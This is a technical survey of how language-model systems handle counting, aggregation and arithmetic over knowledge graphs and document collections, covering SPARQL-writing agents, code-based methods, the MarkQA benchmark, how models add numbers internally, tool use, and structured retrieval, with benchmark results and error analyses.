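Most knowledge graphs are much larger than the one in KQA Pro, and few come with a hundred thousand worked solutions. Current language models already know SPARQL's syntax. *GRASP* (Walter and Bast, 2025) illustrates what they lack with the question "Who was the Governor of Ohio by the end of 2011?" Wikidata represents the office of governor of Ohio as a single entity, Q17989863, and a model working unaided will almost certainly invent a different identifier. The query must also mark the end date as optional, since a governor still in office has none.

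GRASP therefore lets a language model explore the graph before it commits to a query. The model can search for entities by name and for properties by meaning, list sample triples, and run trial queries. It can also check its finished query against a list of rules and revise it. *SPINACH* (2024) works similarly on Wikidata. Its prompt tells the model to start with very simple fragments, run each one, and add one piece at a time.

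GRASP shows the model at most ten rows of any result, the first five and the last five. This does not limit the count, because the database counts all the matches and returns one number, so the model does not need to see them all. In a system that puts retrieved facts in a prompt, the same limit would cap the count at ten.

#### The TEXT2SPARQL contest

The second TEXT2SPARQL challenge, held in 2026, had eight entries. It used 50 questions about DBpedia, a public graph drawn from Wikipedia, and 50 about a company's private graph, with each set in two languages. Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2026) report the F1 scores in *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge*. The scores given here are for their own system, which won, and for two agents that explore.

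| System | Language model | DBpedia, English | DBpedia, Spanish | Company, English | Company, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARQL-LLM | GPT-5.2 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| ARUQULA, best version | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| GRASP | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

SPARQL-LLM retrieves solved questions similar to the new one, along with descriptions of the relevant classes, and puts them in the prompt instead of exploring the graph. The model then writes a query. A program checks the query against the graph's structure and sends any error messages back to the model so it can try again.

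I would not conclude from the table that exploring works worse. SPARQL-LLM ran on a larger model than its rivals, and its examples included the previous year's test questions. In earlier tests, Smeros and colleagues found that removing the examples hurt their system more than removing anything else. The scoring may also have penalised GRASP for extra output. On the English company questions, GRASP had a recall of 0.80 but a precision of 0.44, so it returned most of the right values along with many others. The scorer pools every column of a result, so a query that correctly lists countries but adds the number of cities in each loses points.

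The scores also combine all kinds of question, so they can't isolate counting.

#### Lookups and compositional questions in October 2026

Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, tested seven current models as query-writing agents on UniProt, a protein database. In trial runs, the agents answered simple lookups almost perfectly, so the researchers made the other questions harder by adding more joins, filters and aggregation. They aimed for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to get 50% to 80% of these harder questions right. On the final test of 70 lookups and 140 compositional questions, Sonnet still got 95.6% of the attempts right.

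Three open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored between 81% and 82%. Gemma-4-31B scored 15.7%, and Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely submitted an answer, scored 1.6%.

On 170 human-written questions for the same database, Sonnet's accuracy was 11.8%. Part of the drop from 95.6% probably comes from the questions rather than the queries. The researchers had screened their generated questions for ambiguity and added a clause wherever a different reading would change the answer. Answers also had to match the reference exactly, which is a strict test when a question leaves its scope open. Even so, 95.6% is best read as the accuracy on questions that already specify exactly what belongs in the set.

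### Writing the facts as Python

A model can write a general-purpose program instead of a query. *KG2Code* first retrieves a small part of the graph and turns it into Python, with one line for each entity and each triple. It then adds the question and the first line of a function. The language model writes the rest of the function, alternating between comments that explain the next step and code that performs it.

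In the paper's worked example, the first block of code finds the screenwriters of the film *Two Mafiosi Against Goldfinger*. The second keeps those who died in Rome, which leaves Dino Verde and Sandro Continenza. The last block takes the length of that list, which is 2.

Code in the same style for D's actors would look like this, with `films` already holding F1 and F2:

```python
actors = []
for film in films:
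    for u, v, data in graph.edges(data=True):
        if u == film and data.get("relation") == "stars":
            actors.append(v)
return len(actors)
```

It returns 4 because a Python list keeps both copies of B. Replacing the last line with `return len(set(actors))` gives 3. Switching languages does not remove the need to decide whether to count duplicates.

The main results combine all question types. The figures below are for the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B and show the share of questions for which the whole answer was right.

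| Method | WikiWebQuestions | LC-QuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to write SPARQL | 39.1% | 18.5% |
| Reads the triples as text | 50.1% | 42.3% |
| Reads the triples as text, trained to reason in steps | 61.0% | 70.8% |
| KG2Code | 64.1% | 74.8% |

The closest comparison is with the model in the third row, which learned from the same set of questions. KG2Code beats it by three to four points. The much larger gap to SPARQL is harder to interpret because KG2Code was given about 100 triples, including those the correct query uses, while the SPARQL writer had to find the right identifiers in all of Wikidata. On LC-QuAD 2.0, the SPARQL writer returned nothing for 62% of the questions.

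When the code does not run, KG2Code falls back on the model's last comment, such as "length: 2", for the answer. A count taken from that comment is the model's own tally, produced without running a program. Without this fallback, KG2Code would have left 17.6% of the LC-QuAD 2.0 questions unanswered. On questions with several answers, running the code worked better than reading the comments, which tended to leave some entities out.

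In *Wikidata Search Traces*, Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues (2026) combined code with exploration. They gave models 13 functions for looking things up in Wikidata and compared two ways of using them. In one, the model called a function and read the result in its prompt. In the other, it called the functions from Python and kept the results in variables, so only what it chose to print appeared in its prompt.

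With Python, gpt-6-luna answered 61 of 100 questions correctly, up from 49 without it, and Qwen3.8-27B answered 74, up from 60. On multi-hop questions, gpt-6-luna's average number of lookups rose from 13 to more than 15,000, while the amount of text it processed barely increased. This should help with counting a large set, because the program can collect every member without the model reading any of them. But the comparison allowed the Python version many more lookups, and only a small share of the questions asked for a count, a maximum or a minimum. Multi-hop questions also remained difficult, and the best result on them was 28 correct out of 50.

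### Queries that run and miscount

A database reports an error if a query breaks the rules of the language. It has no way to detect that a valid query answers a different question. Suppose the example graph also records classes for people and awards for films, and contains a second director called D. Each of these mistakes gives a query that runs normally, where the right answer is 3:

| Mistake | Result | Reason |
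|---|---|---|
| COUNT without DISTINCT | 4 | B appears in both films |
| Counting `?film` instead of `?actor` | 2 | there are two different films, even with DISTINCT |
| Requiring the class "film actor", which the graph gives only to A and C | 2 | B drops out |
| Requiring an award, which only F1 has | 2 | F2's cast drops out |
| Starting from the other D, whose one film has five actors | 5 | wrong entity |

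Selection errors like the last three seem much more common than wrong operations. Orzechowski and colleagues had two people classify a sample of agents' wrong answers that automatic checks had missed. The two agreed on the cause of 41. In 21 of these, the query followed the wrong path through the graph, and in 13 it used the wrong filter or scope. None had the wrong aggregation.

Smeros and colleagues found a similar pattern in their system's errors on 100 English questions about DBpedia. The most common error, in 20 of 43 cases, was using the wrong one of two properties with the same name. For example, DBpedia has both `dbo:origin` and `dbp:origin`, and a count based on one will miss facts recorded only under the other. The system made no mistakes with the syntax for sorting and taking the top result.

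In 11 of the 43 cases, the contest's reference query was less accurate than SPARQL-LLM's. For "Which country has the highest population?", the reference query sorted everything with a population, not just countries, and returned Mudikandam, an Indian village that the data lists with 9.2 quintillion inhabitants. SPARQL-LLM's query matched the question by requiring a country, but it returned the Commonwealth of Nations, which the data wrongly classes as one.

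#### Trying to catch the errors automatically

Empty results, the obvious warning sign, reveal very few wrong answers. Orzechowski and colleagues calculated that rerunning every query that returned nothing would have caught 2.5% of the agents' wrong answers, because the rest came with plausible results.

They mainly studied a more elaborate check that uses an ontology, a formal description of the classes and properties in a graph. If the ontology states that only people have birth dates and that no city is a person, a program can reject a query for the birth date of a city. The researchers planted errors in correct queries, including 245 that changed the meaning without changing the types of things involved, such as swapping COUNT for COUNT(DISTINCT) or the minimum for the maximum. The check caught none of these 245, whether it used the published ontology or one the researchers derived from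 the data, because a count of actors and a count of distinct actors involve the same classes.

A language model that read the question alongside the query did better, catching all 41 of the changed meanings that it judged. It was less reliable on the agents' real answers, where it caught 40% of the wrong ones and objected to 16% of the right ones. When the agents tried again after its objections, they corrected 40 answers but changed 83 right answers to wrong ones, because most of the answers had been right to begin with and even a modest rate of false alarms affected many of them.

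### Counting values that a language model supplied

All these systems except GenSPARQL count only the facts in the graph. GenSPARQL uses a language model to supply the playing positions missing from its World Cup graph. Its new operator, GENOP, contains a prompt such as "Position of {?name}?". For each player that the rest of the query finds, the database inserts the name, sends the prompt to the language model, and treats the reply as a stored value.

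The database applies its ordinary conditions first, so a query about Argentina's squad sends 26 prompts rather than one for each of the 1,248 players in the graph.

Wu and colleagues scored individual answers, 55% to 59% of which were right, rather than totals, but the effect on a count is easy to work out. Suppose a squad of $N$ players has $K$ defenders. The model recognises a real defender with probability $r$ and wrongly labels any other player a defender with probability $f$. The database then counts the labels exactly, and on average it returns

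$$rK + f(N-K).$$

Suppose 9 of Argentina's 26 players are defenders. If the model is right 58% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three positions, $r$ is 0.58 and $f$ is 0.14. The average count is 7.6. If the mistakes are also independent, the count is exactly 9 about 15% of the time. In nearly all of those cases, the number is right only because the missed defenders and the players wrongly counted as defenders cancel out. The chance that the query finds exactly the right nine players is less than one in a thousand.

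More players would make the count steadier but no more accurate. If 430 of the 1,248 players were defenders, the same error rates would give a count of about 364 on average, and relabelling the players at those rates would rarely give a count close to 430. The average is right only if defenders make up a quarter of the players, because evenly spread mistakes pull every position towards an equal share.

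Anyone who knew the two error rates could correct for this. If the query returns $C$, the estimate is

$$\hat{K} = \frac{C - fN}{r - f},$$

which turns 364 back into about 430. That requires checking a sample of the model's labels by hand, and the result is an estimate with a margin of error, although the query returns a plain whole number. Wu and colleagues leave the question of how to carry such uncertainty through a query to future work.

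A query for defenders also misses any defender without a position label, and Qwen3-8B gave no position for a quarter of the players.

Sorting is even more fragile, because one error can decide the result. Two of the three models gave the right birth year for about 90% of the Nobel laureates they answered for. But if a model dated one laureate's birth two centuries too early, a query for the earliest-born laureate would return that person, much as the search for the most populous country returned Mudikandam.

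## Arithmetic across several facts: MarkQA

Arithmetic often needs several sets of facts, while a count needs only one. For example, answering "How far does F2's budget exceed the average budget of D's films?" requires following one chain of hops to F2's budget and another to the budgets of all D's films before subtracting the average.

| Step | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From F2, follow *budget* | retrieval | 12 million |
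| From D, follow *directed* and then *budget* | retrieval | 8 million and 12 million |
| Average the budgets of D's films | calculation | 10 million |
| Subtract the average from F2's budget | calculation | 2 million |

An error in either chain makes the answer wrong. If the graph lacked F1's budget, the average would be 12 million and the answer would be zero. The numbers also have to be comparable. If the graph gave F1's budget in pounds and F2's in dollars, a program could still subtract them, but the result would be meaningless. Values that change over time, such as prices and populations, must also have matching dates.

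*MarkQA* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines numerical questions recursively. Each question applies a function to one or more arguments, and each argument can be a constant, a value from the graph, or the answer to another numerical question. This allows many query structures. MarkQA describes entities using six patterns of one or two hops, such as "the place where the child of Llewelyn Lloyd died". If a plain name counts as a seventh, a calculation with two operands can take 7² = 49 forms and one with three can take 343, without counting the choice of operation. A model that learns to write queries from examples will see only some of these forms in training.

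### From 950 questions to 31,902

Ten graduate students wrote the original questions for MarkQA, covering 318 numerical properties in Wikidata. Every question had to involve at least one computation. Three other people then judged whether each question was meaningful and whether someone might really ask it, leaving 950 questions. One example in the paper is how many times longer the longest aircraft carrier is than the shortest.

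Annotators broke each question into steps in plain English and wrote a matching program in PyQL, a language that Huang and colleagues designed for the purpose. PyQL is a set of Python functions that each add a step to a query. For the question about F2, `add_fact` would link D to the films, `add_quantity` would fetch the budgets, `add_avg` would average them and `sub` would do the subtraction. Software turns the program into SPARQL, so the database does the arithmetic. PyQL programs are about 40% shorter than the equivalent queries, and they rule out some mistakes. For example, the counting function always includes DISTINCT.

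To expand the set, the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword the questions, swapped in other entities, and replaced some names with descriptions. The resulting 31,902 questions have 1,054 different query structures, compared with 135 in the much larger KQA Pro. They average 2.5 operations each, compared with about 0.6 in KQA Pro. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 questions and accepted 89.

### Which step failed

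Huang and colleagues trained three systems to write either SPARQL or PyQL: T5-base, a small language model, and GMT and QDTQA, two specialised systems for knowledge graph questions. About a quarter of the test questions resembled the training questions, another quarter combined familiar relations in new ways, and half involved relations or classes that never appeared in training.

| System | Output | All questions | Similar to training | New combinations | New relations or classes |
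|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | SPARQL | 34.2% | 70.1% | 53.7% | 6.3% |
| T5-base | PyQL | 40.7% | 78.3% | 63.1% | 10.4% |
| GMT | PyQL | 43.6% | 82.1% | 68.3% | 11.7% |
| QDTQA | PyQL | 44.1% | 85.5% | 72.0% | 9.1% |

The scores for T5-base with PyQL also show how extra hops affect accuracy.

| How the question identifies its entities | All questions | Similar to training | New combinations | New relations or classes |
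|---|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 42.0% | 85.4% | 64.3% | 12.9% |
| Description that needs one hop | 43.3% | 70.1% | 70.2% | 6.5% |
| Description that needs two hops | 28.7% | 55.6% | 44.8% | 2.3% |

On questions similar to those in training, one extra hop lowered scores by 15 points. It seems harmless in the first column only because fewer of the one-hop questions involve new relations or classes. A second hop lowered scores in every column.

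Huang and colleagues also examined 100 of GMT's wrong answers. The program used the wrong entity in 42, the wrong relation in 26, and the wrong sequence of steps in 28. The other four programs broke the rules of PyQL. None was a miscalculation, because the database did the calculations.

A second experiment makes choosing the steps look as important as finding the facts, although the figures above suggest that finding the facts was the main problem. When T5-base received the correct entities and relations, its score rose only from 40.7% to 57.6%, eliminating less than a third of its errors. Many of the questions with a wrong entity would probably have failed even with the right one. On questions with new relations or classes, T5-base still got only 31.9% right.

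### How a language model adds

If a system puts the budgets in a prompt instead of writing a query, the language model also has to do the arithmetic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) give a well-supported account of how models add small numbers. They tested three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 77% to 98% of the sums right without writing out any steps.

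Inside these models, the vector for a number records its rough size and its position on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The position of a number $a$ on a circle with period $T$ is

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right).$$

On the circle with period 10, all numbers with the same last digit share a position, much as 3 a.m. and 3 p.m. do on a clock face. To add two numbers, a model can add their angles. For 8 + 12, the angles as fractions of a full turn are:

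| Period | 8 | 12 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | the answer is even |
| 5 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1, the same as 0 | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 8/10 | 2/10 | 1, the same as 0 | it ends in 0 |
| 100 | 8/100 | 12/100 | 20/100 | it is 20 or 120 |

The rough size then rules out 120. The circle with period 100 nearly determines the answer by itself, but neighbouring numbers on it are less than four degrees apart, so a little noise could turn 20 into 21. The smaller circles probably help prevent that.

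To check that the models use this code, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced the vector for the first number with the fitted code for a different number. This raised the score of the new sum's answer 86% as much as inserting that number's real vector did. With a polynomial code that had the same number of terms, the figure was 37%.

They could not isolate the step that combines the two codes, and they suspect models may use other methods as well. They tested only numbers that fit in a single token. A budget written as 12,000,000 takes several tokens, so a model also has to line up the pieces and carry between them.

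### Longer numbers and harder operations

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this. It gave seven systems 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every system except the one that could run code. Most systems already made some mistakes at 20 digits.

Two kinds of error account for 92% of the mistakes by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88% of those by Claude Opus 4.1 and 63% of those by GPT-5. One is misalignment, where the model in effect shifts one number sideways before adding. The other is a wrong carry after a column that adds to exactly 9 or 10, where being off by one changes whether there is a carry. Tokenization explained little about counting whole items, but it matters more here. GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three and was more accurate when the number of digits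 was a multiple of three.

Carry errors build up as gaps in recall do. About a fifth of columns involve a close carry, so a model that got 1% of close carries wrong would avoid these errors in 86% of 75-digit sums and 98% of eight-digit ones. Such an error is therefore unlikely when adding two film budgets.

Other operations are harder. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) compared eight models at their lowest and highest reasoning settings. These are the shares of exactly correct answers for two of the models.

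| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, maximal reasoning | DeepSeek V3.1, no reasoning | DeepSeek V3.1, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest or smallest of a list | 98.8% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Addition and subtraction | 76.6% | 98.4% | 74.6% | 92.4% |
| Multiplication | 14.2% | 97.8% | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Division | 6.6% | 91.4% | 16.4% | 54.0% |
| Average of a list | 33.2% | 73.8% | 42.6% | 71.2% |

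Reasoning helped enormously, but GPT-5 used about 3,600 tokens per average with it and about 20 without. (Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators but could not verify that the commercial ones obeyed.)

The numbers in this test have up to 15 significant digits, far more precision than most questions about a knowledge graph need. GPT-5 with maximal reasoning got 73.8% of the averages exactly right, but it scored 96% on a measure of how many leading digits are correct.

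However, subtraction can magnify a small percentage error. If a model put the average budget of D's films at 10.1 million instead of 10 million, a 1% error, it would conclude that F2 exceeds the average by 1.9 million instead of 2 million, a 5% error. The closer F2's budget is to the average, the larger the percentage error in the difference.

### Decimals, units and dates

Language models became known for saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes this to tokenization: the model receives the digits after the point as "11" and "9", and 11 is larger. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) investigates the hypothesis that a similar error in Llama 3.1 8B depends on the prompt's format. If changing the format can remove the error without changing the numbers, tokenization cannot be the whole cause.

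Ordinary decimals are no longer much of a problem for language models. In the tests by Kreitner and colleagues, every model picked the largest or smallest number at least 95% of the time, even without reasoning. Comparing numbers in different notations is harder. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), GPT-4.1 got more than 92% of such comparisons right, but the best of the open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters got only 70%.

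Comparing quantities in different units adds a conversion step. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven open-weight models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart but dropped sharply when the larger was less than about 1.6 times the smaller.

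The models do not seem to convert both lengths to the same unit before comparing them. When the lengths are 110 cm and 1.2 m, the larger number favours the first and the larger unit favours the second. For close comparisons of metric lengths by Qwen3-4B, these two cues predicted 76% of the variation in the model's preference, while the true difference in length predicted 2%. The models in this experiment answered without writing out a conversion.

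Writing out the steps does not always prevent unit errors. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) describes tests in which researchers planted a wrong conversion in a model's reasoning. GPT-4o mini used the wrong value in its later steps, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was largely unaffected.

Currencies are harder still because exchange rates change. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) tested seven open-weight models on fiscal facts. They averaged 63% when the question used US dollars but 39% when it used the local currency. The models also had to recall the fact, so only part of the drop comes from converting currencies.

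Dates are irregular because months and years vary in length. *PRIMETIME* (Gaere and von Wangenheim, 2025) asked models to add 250 days to a date, using nine versions of the prompt. Depending on the version, GPT-5 scored 88% to 97% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 24% to 100%. Wrong answers were typically more than 100 days off.

They also asked whether someone who needs 250 days to prepare would be ready for an event on a given date. Claude Opus 4.5 got all of these yes-or-no questions right when told to reason step by step, but only 54% to 68% without that instruction, slightly better than guessing.

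Models also make mistakes with calendars and clocks. Models in *SPAN* (2025) averaged 34.5% on questions that require converting dates between calendars, despite writing out their reasoning. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) gives the example of adding a minute to 1:59 a.m. on the night the clocks go forward, which makes it 3:00 a.m. After training on such problems, models scored 75% to 87% on generated questions but only 37% to 45% on HumanTime-500, a separate set.

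### Letting a program calculate

*PAL* (2022), short for Program-aided Language Models, helped establish the usual remedy. The language model writes its reasoning as a program, and an interpreter runs it. For the question about F2, the program could be:

```python
budgets = {"F1": 8_000_000, "F2": 12_000_000}
average = sum(budgets.values()) / len(budgets)
print(budgets["F2"] - average)
```

The model has to copy the budgets and choose the formula, but it never has to work out that the average is 10 million.

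*Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (Liu and Ran, 2026) measures how much this helps. Models answered word problems that combine addition, subtraction and multiplication, either by explaining their working in prose or by writing a program in Lean, a programming language also used for proofs. These are the scores on problems with six-digit numbers, with the models' built-in thinking turned off.

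| Model | 2 operations, prose | 2 operations, program | 6 operations, prose | 6 operations, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 95% | 100% | 76% | 94% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 73% | 100% | 21% | 92% |

The results of Kreitner and colleagues suggest that thinking would narrow these gaps but use many more tokens. Lean itself does not seem essential. In a separate test with a version of Qwen3-8B trained for each format, Python programs scored 95.0%, Lean programs 94.6% and prose 38.4%.

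All 500 of the Python programs in that test ran, but 25 gave the wrong answer. This kind of failure is clearer in the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B. As the number of operations rose from two to four, the share of its Lean programs that ran fell only from 98% to 96%, but the share with the right answer fell from 87% to 44%.

A tool also helps only if the model uses it properly. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution added long numbers far more reliably than the other systems, but it still made mistakes when it didn't run code or miscopied the result. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) points out that a model may skip the tool when a multiplication looks easy, and then get the answer wrong.

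Kreitner and colleagues call tools and long reasoning "crutches", partly because waiting for a tool takes time. They propose representing each number as a single token based on its binary form. A small model trained this way got 97.8% of multiplications exactly right, compared with 29.0% with ordinary tokens. This could help with long calculations inside a model, but a system that queries a knowledge graph already has a database that can do the arithmetic.

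A calculator prevents only some of the errors in a longer calculation. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) lists seven errors a model can make when it adds and subtracts a series of numbers step by step. Running a program eliminates two of them, miscalculating a step and miscopying an intermediate result. The model can still write down the wrong number or operation, misread a sign, or include too few or too many steps.

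In the question about F2, each of these mistakes would give a program that runs normally:

| Mistake | Program's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The search missed F1's budget | 0 | 2 million |
| The program subtracts the total instead of the average | −8 million | 2 million |
| The program leaves F2 out of the average | 4 million | 2 million |
| F1's budget is in pounds worth $1.25 each, but the program treats it as dollars | 2 million | 1 million |

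A reader might notice that −8 million makes no sense, but the other three answers look plausible.

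## Counting and totalling over documents

Companies and public bodies keep many of their facts in contracts, reports and CVs rather than in a knowledge graph. Suppose the budgets of director D's films appear only in press articles, one per film. To work out the average budget, a system has to find every article, read the budget in each, and average them. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the usual way to answer questions from documents, is poorly suited to finding every article.

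### One passage or every passage

A standard RAG system cuts documents into chunks of a few hundred tokens. It compares them with the question as vectors, as KAPING does with triples, and puts the k most similar chunks in a language model's prompt. To answer where Michael Phelps was born, it needs only one chunk among those k that states his birthplace. If ten others contain the same fact, missing them does no harm.

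*Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (Koshorek, Granot and colleagues, 2025) gives a contrasting example, the question "Who is the youngest candidate?" for a collection of CVs. The system needs the age in every CV, but it can retrieve only a fixed number, k. The same limit applies to triples retrieved from a graph.

Similarity is a poor guide to which passages belong in the set. Lin (2026), in *Structure-then-Query*, gives the example of a question about people born before 1985. A passage about someone born in 1990 resembles the question about as closely as a passage about someone born in 1980. Similarity search can miss relevant evidence even within one long document. In *Beyond Top-K* (2026), it never found the evidence for 13 of 51 questions, compared with 7 for a standard keyword search.

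Raising k does not solve the problem. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* tests this on 45 research papers, with questions such as how many datasets researchers use for a certain task. As k rose from 5 to 50, ordinary retrieval never found more than about 9% of the relevant chunks. The average error grew from 46% to 186% of the true count, presumably because the model, GPT-4o mini, counted things in the irrelevant chunks.

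The errors can be hard to notice. Koshorek and colleagues asked for the average number of goals per football World Cup, using 22 Wikipedia articles, one for each tournament.

| What reached the model | Tournaments | Total goals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 most similar chunks | 13 | 1,739 | 133.8 |
| As many articles as fit in the prompt | 8 | 954 | 119.3 |
| All the articles | 22 | 2,720 | 123.6 |

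The model divided correctly each time, and both wrong averages are within 9% of the right one. The error would have been larger for a question about total goals, because 1,739 is 36% too low.

### Structured RAG, step by step

Koshorek and colleagues built S-RAG, a system that turns the documents into a table before anyone asks a question. It assumes that every document describes the same kind of thing, such as a hotel or a job candidate, so each one can become a row.

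1. **Infer a schema.** A language model reads 12 sample documents and 10 sample questions and proposes the table's columns. Each column has a name, a type, a description and some example values. The model revises the list over four rounds.
2. **Extract one record per document.** The model reads each document and fills in a value for every column, or leaves it empty. A program checks that each value has the right type.
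3. **Translate the question.** The model turns the question into SQL. It sees the schema and a summary of each column, such as the smallest and largest number, which helps it match the question's wording to the stored values.
4. **Execute the query.** The database computes the result, and the model puts it into words.

For three press articles about films, the table might be:

| film | director | budget_usd |
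|---|---|---|
| F1 | D | 8,000,000 |
| F2 | D | 12,000,000 |
| F4 | E | 5,000,000 |

The query `SELECT AVG(budget_usd) FROM films WHERE director = 'D'` returns 10 million, however many articles the collection holds.

S-RAG could not easily count the actors in D's films, though. Its columns cannot hold lists, because those would require several linked tables. Instead, S-RAG instructs the model to create a yes/no column for each possible value. That works for a hotel's facilities, but a table of films would need a column for every actor.

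Koshorek and colleagues tested S-RAG on three sets of questions. *Hotels* has 193 questions about 350 invented hotel pages. *World Cup* uses the 22 Wikipedia articles with their main summary tables removed. The third set is 50 questions from FinanceBench, an existing benchmark based on long company filings. The first two systems in the table below used OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to write the answers, while S-RAG used the weaker GPT-4o. The figures are the share of answers that a language model judged correct.

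| System | Hotels | World Cup | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 33.1% | 67.6% | 59.8% |
| Prompt filled with documents | 47.3% | 44.1% | 4.0% |
| OpenAI's file search | 18.4% | 56.6% | 59.3% |
| S-RAG, inferred schema | 51.8% | 76.9% | 23.4% |
| S-RAG, schema prepared by people | 89.9% | 85.6% | 72.5% |

The World Cup scores are hard to interpret because o3 answered 71.2% of those questions correctly without any documents. It answered only 4.9% of the Hotels questions correctly that way, so the Hotels column is a better test of the systems.

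The schema matters most there. Replacing the inferred schema with one prepared by people added 38 points. The prepared schema covered every attribute needed to answer the questions, so 89.9% is closer to an upper limit than to what a new user should expect. Koshorek and colleagues report that preparing it took only a few hours.

### Errors that extraction adds

An inferred schema can lack a column that a question needs, or describe a column too vaguely. For FinanceBench, the model described one column as "The capital expenditure of the company", without mentioning units. It then recorded two values as 1, one meaning a million and the other a billion. A query that adds up this column runs without an error but returns a meaningless total. Problems like this help explain why S-RAG with an inferred schema scored less than half as high as ordinary retrieval on FinanceBench.

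Empty cells cause a quieter error, because SQL leaves them out of an average without a warning.

Small error rates also add up, as they do when a model recalls a set from memory. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026), GPT-5 extracted 94.9% of fields correctly from financial texts, but got every field right in only 70.0% of the documents. A total depends on one field from each of many documents, and at 94.9% accuracy per field, a column of 350 values would almost never be entirely right. Extraction from the short hotel pages must have been much more accurate for S-RAG to reach 89.9%.

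Longer documents are likely to be harder. *DTBench* (2026) points out that many table values cannot be copied directly from the text, and that developers of such systems have rarely examined how accurately the systems produce table values.

### Locating the failure

A system that answers from documents can fail at searching, reading or calculating. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, Roig (2025) removes the search step by putting every document in the prompt. In the benchmark, RIKER, a program writes the documents from a database of invented leases, sales reports and staff evaluations, so the right answers are known exactly.

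Answering an aggregation question, such as how many leases a landlord has, requires several documents, whereas finding the monthly rent under a certain lease requires only one.

| Model | Question type | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | one document | 91.4% | 94.0% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | aggregation | 92.6% | 80.8% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | one document | 85.2% | 92.3% | 83.5% |
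| Qwen3-235B | aggregation | 95.5% | 75.5% | 55.5% |

Roig calls Qwen3-235B the best model and highlights its drop from 92.3% to 75.5% at 128,000 tokens, but Qwen3-Next-80B did better on both types of question at that length.

At 32,000 tokens, both models did at least as well on aggregation as on single documents. Aggregation became harder only as the prompt grew. Length may not be the whole reason, because the number of leases rose from 10 to 37 to 60, so the sets to count probably grew too. At 200,000 tokens, Qwen3-Next-80B failed to finish 13.3% of its aggregation answers, typically because it got stuck in a loop. All 33 models in the study have open weights and date from 2025 or earlier, so the best models of late 2026 may handle longer prompts.

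*Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* also requires the system to search for the relevant text. Its main benchmark, AGGBench, mixes the research papers with unrelated documents so that only about 1% of the chunks are relevant. These results are for GPT-4o mini.

| Method | Relevant chunks found | Average error in the count |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 0.8% | 2.3 |
| HippoRAG, which builds a graph from the text | 9.2% | 2.4 |
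| Four agents that search repeatedly | 2.6% to 4.4% | 2.7 to 6.6 |
| DFA, the paper's own system | 21.1% | 3.2 |

The agents found more than ordinary retrieval did, but they discarded relevant chunks while narrowing their results and could not track what they had lost. DFA saves the results of each filtering round, so it can go back if it has removed too much. According to the paper, agents generally have better recall than single-step methods, although HippoRAG found more than twice as much as any of the agents.

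Ordinary retrieval found almost none of the evidence, yet its counts were the closest on average. More than half of the benchmark's questions have answers of five or fewer, so a low guess is rarely far off. The size of the error is therefore a poor measure of whether a system found the evidence.

Recall can be higher than this. DFA found 49.0% of the relevant chunks when it used Gemini 3 Flash. Finding all the relevant chunks is much easier when the documents use regular wording. On a separate set of documents, generated by filling sentence templates with database rows, every search method except ordinary retrieval found between 61% and 89%.

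#### Agents that can also calculate

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGORA*, gave agents a folder of workplace documents and let them search the files and run programs. The benchmark has 362 questions and 9,664 documents in eight fields. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 59.4% correctly. On a sample of 40 questions, graduate researchers scored 82.5% and Gemini scored 60.0%. (Guo and colleagues had removed questions that three other models all solved, so the scores understate how well agents do on ordinary questions.)

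Guo and colleagues also labelled the causes of every wrong answer, and concluded that the bottleneck is finding and applying evidence rather than computation. For nearly all the models, the main causes were skipping a necessary document, taking the wrong value from the right document, and ignoring part of the question.

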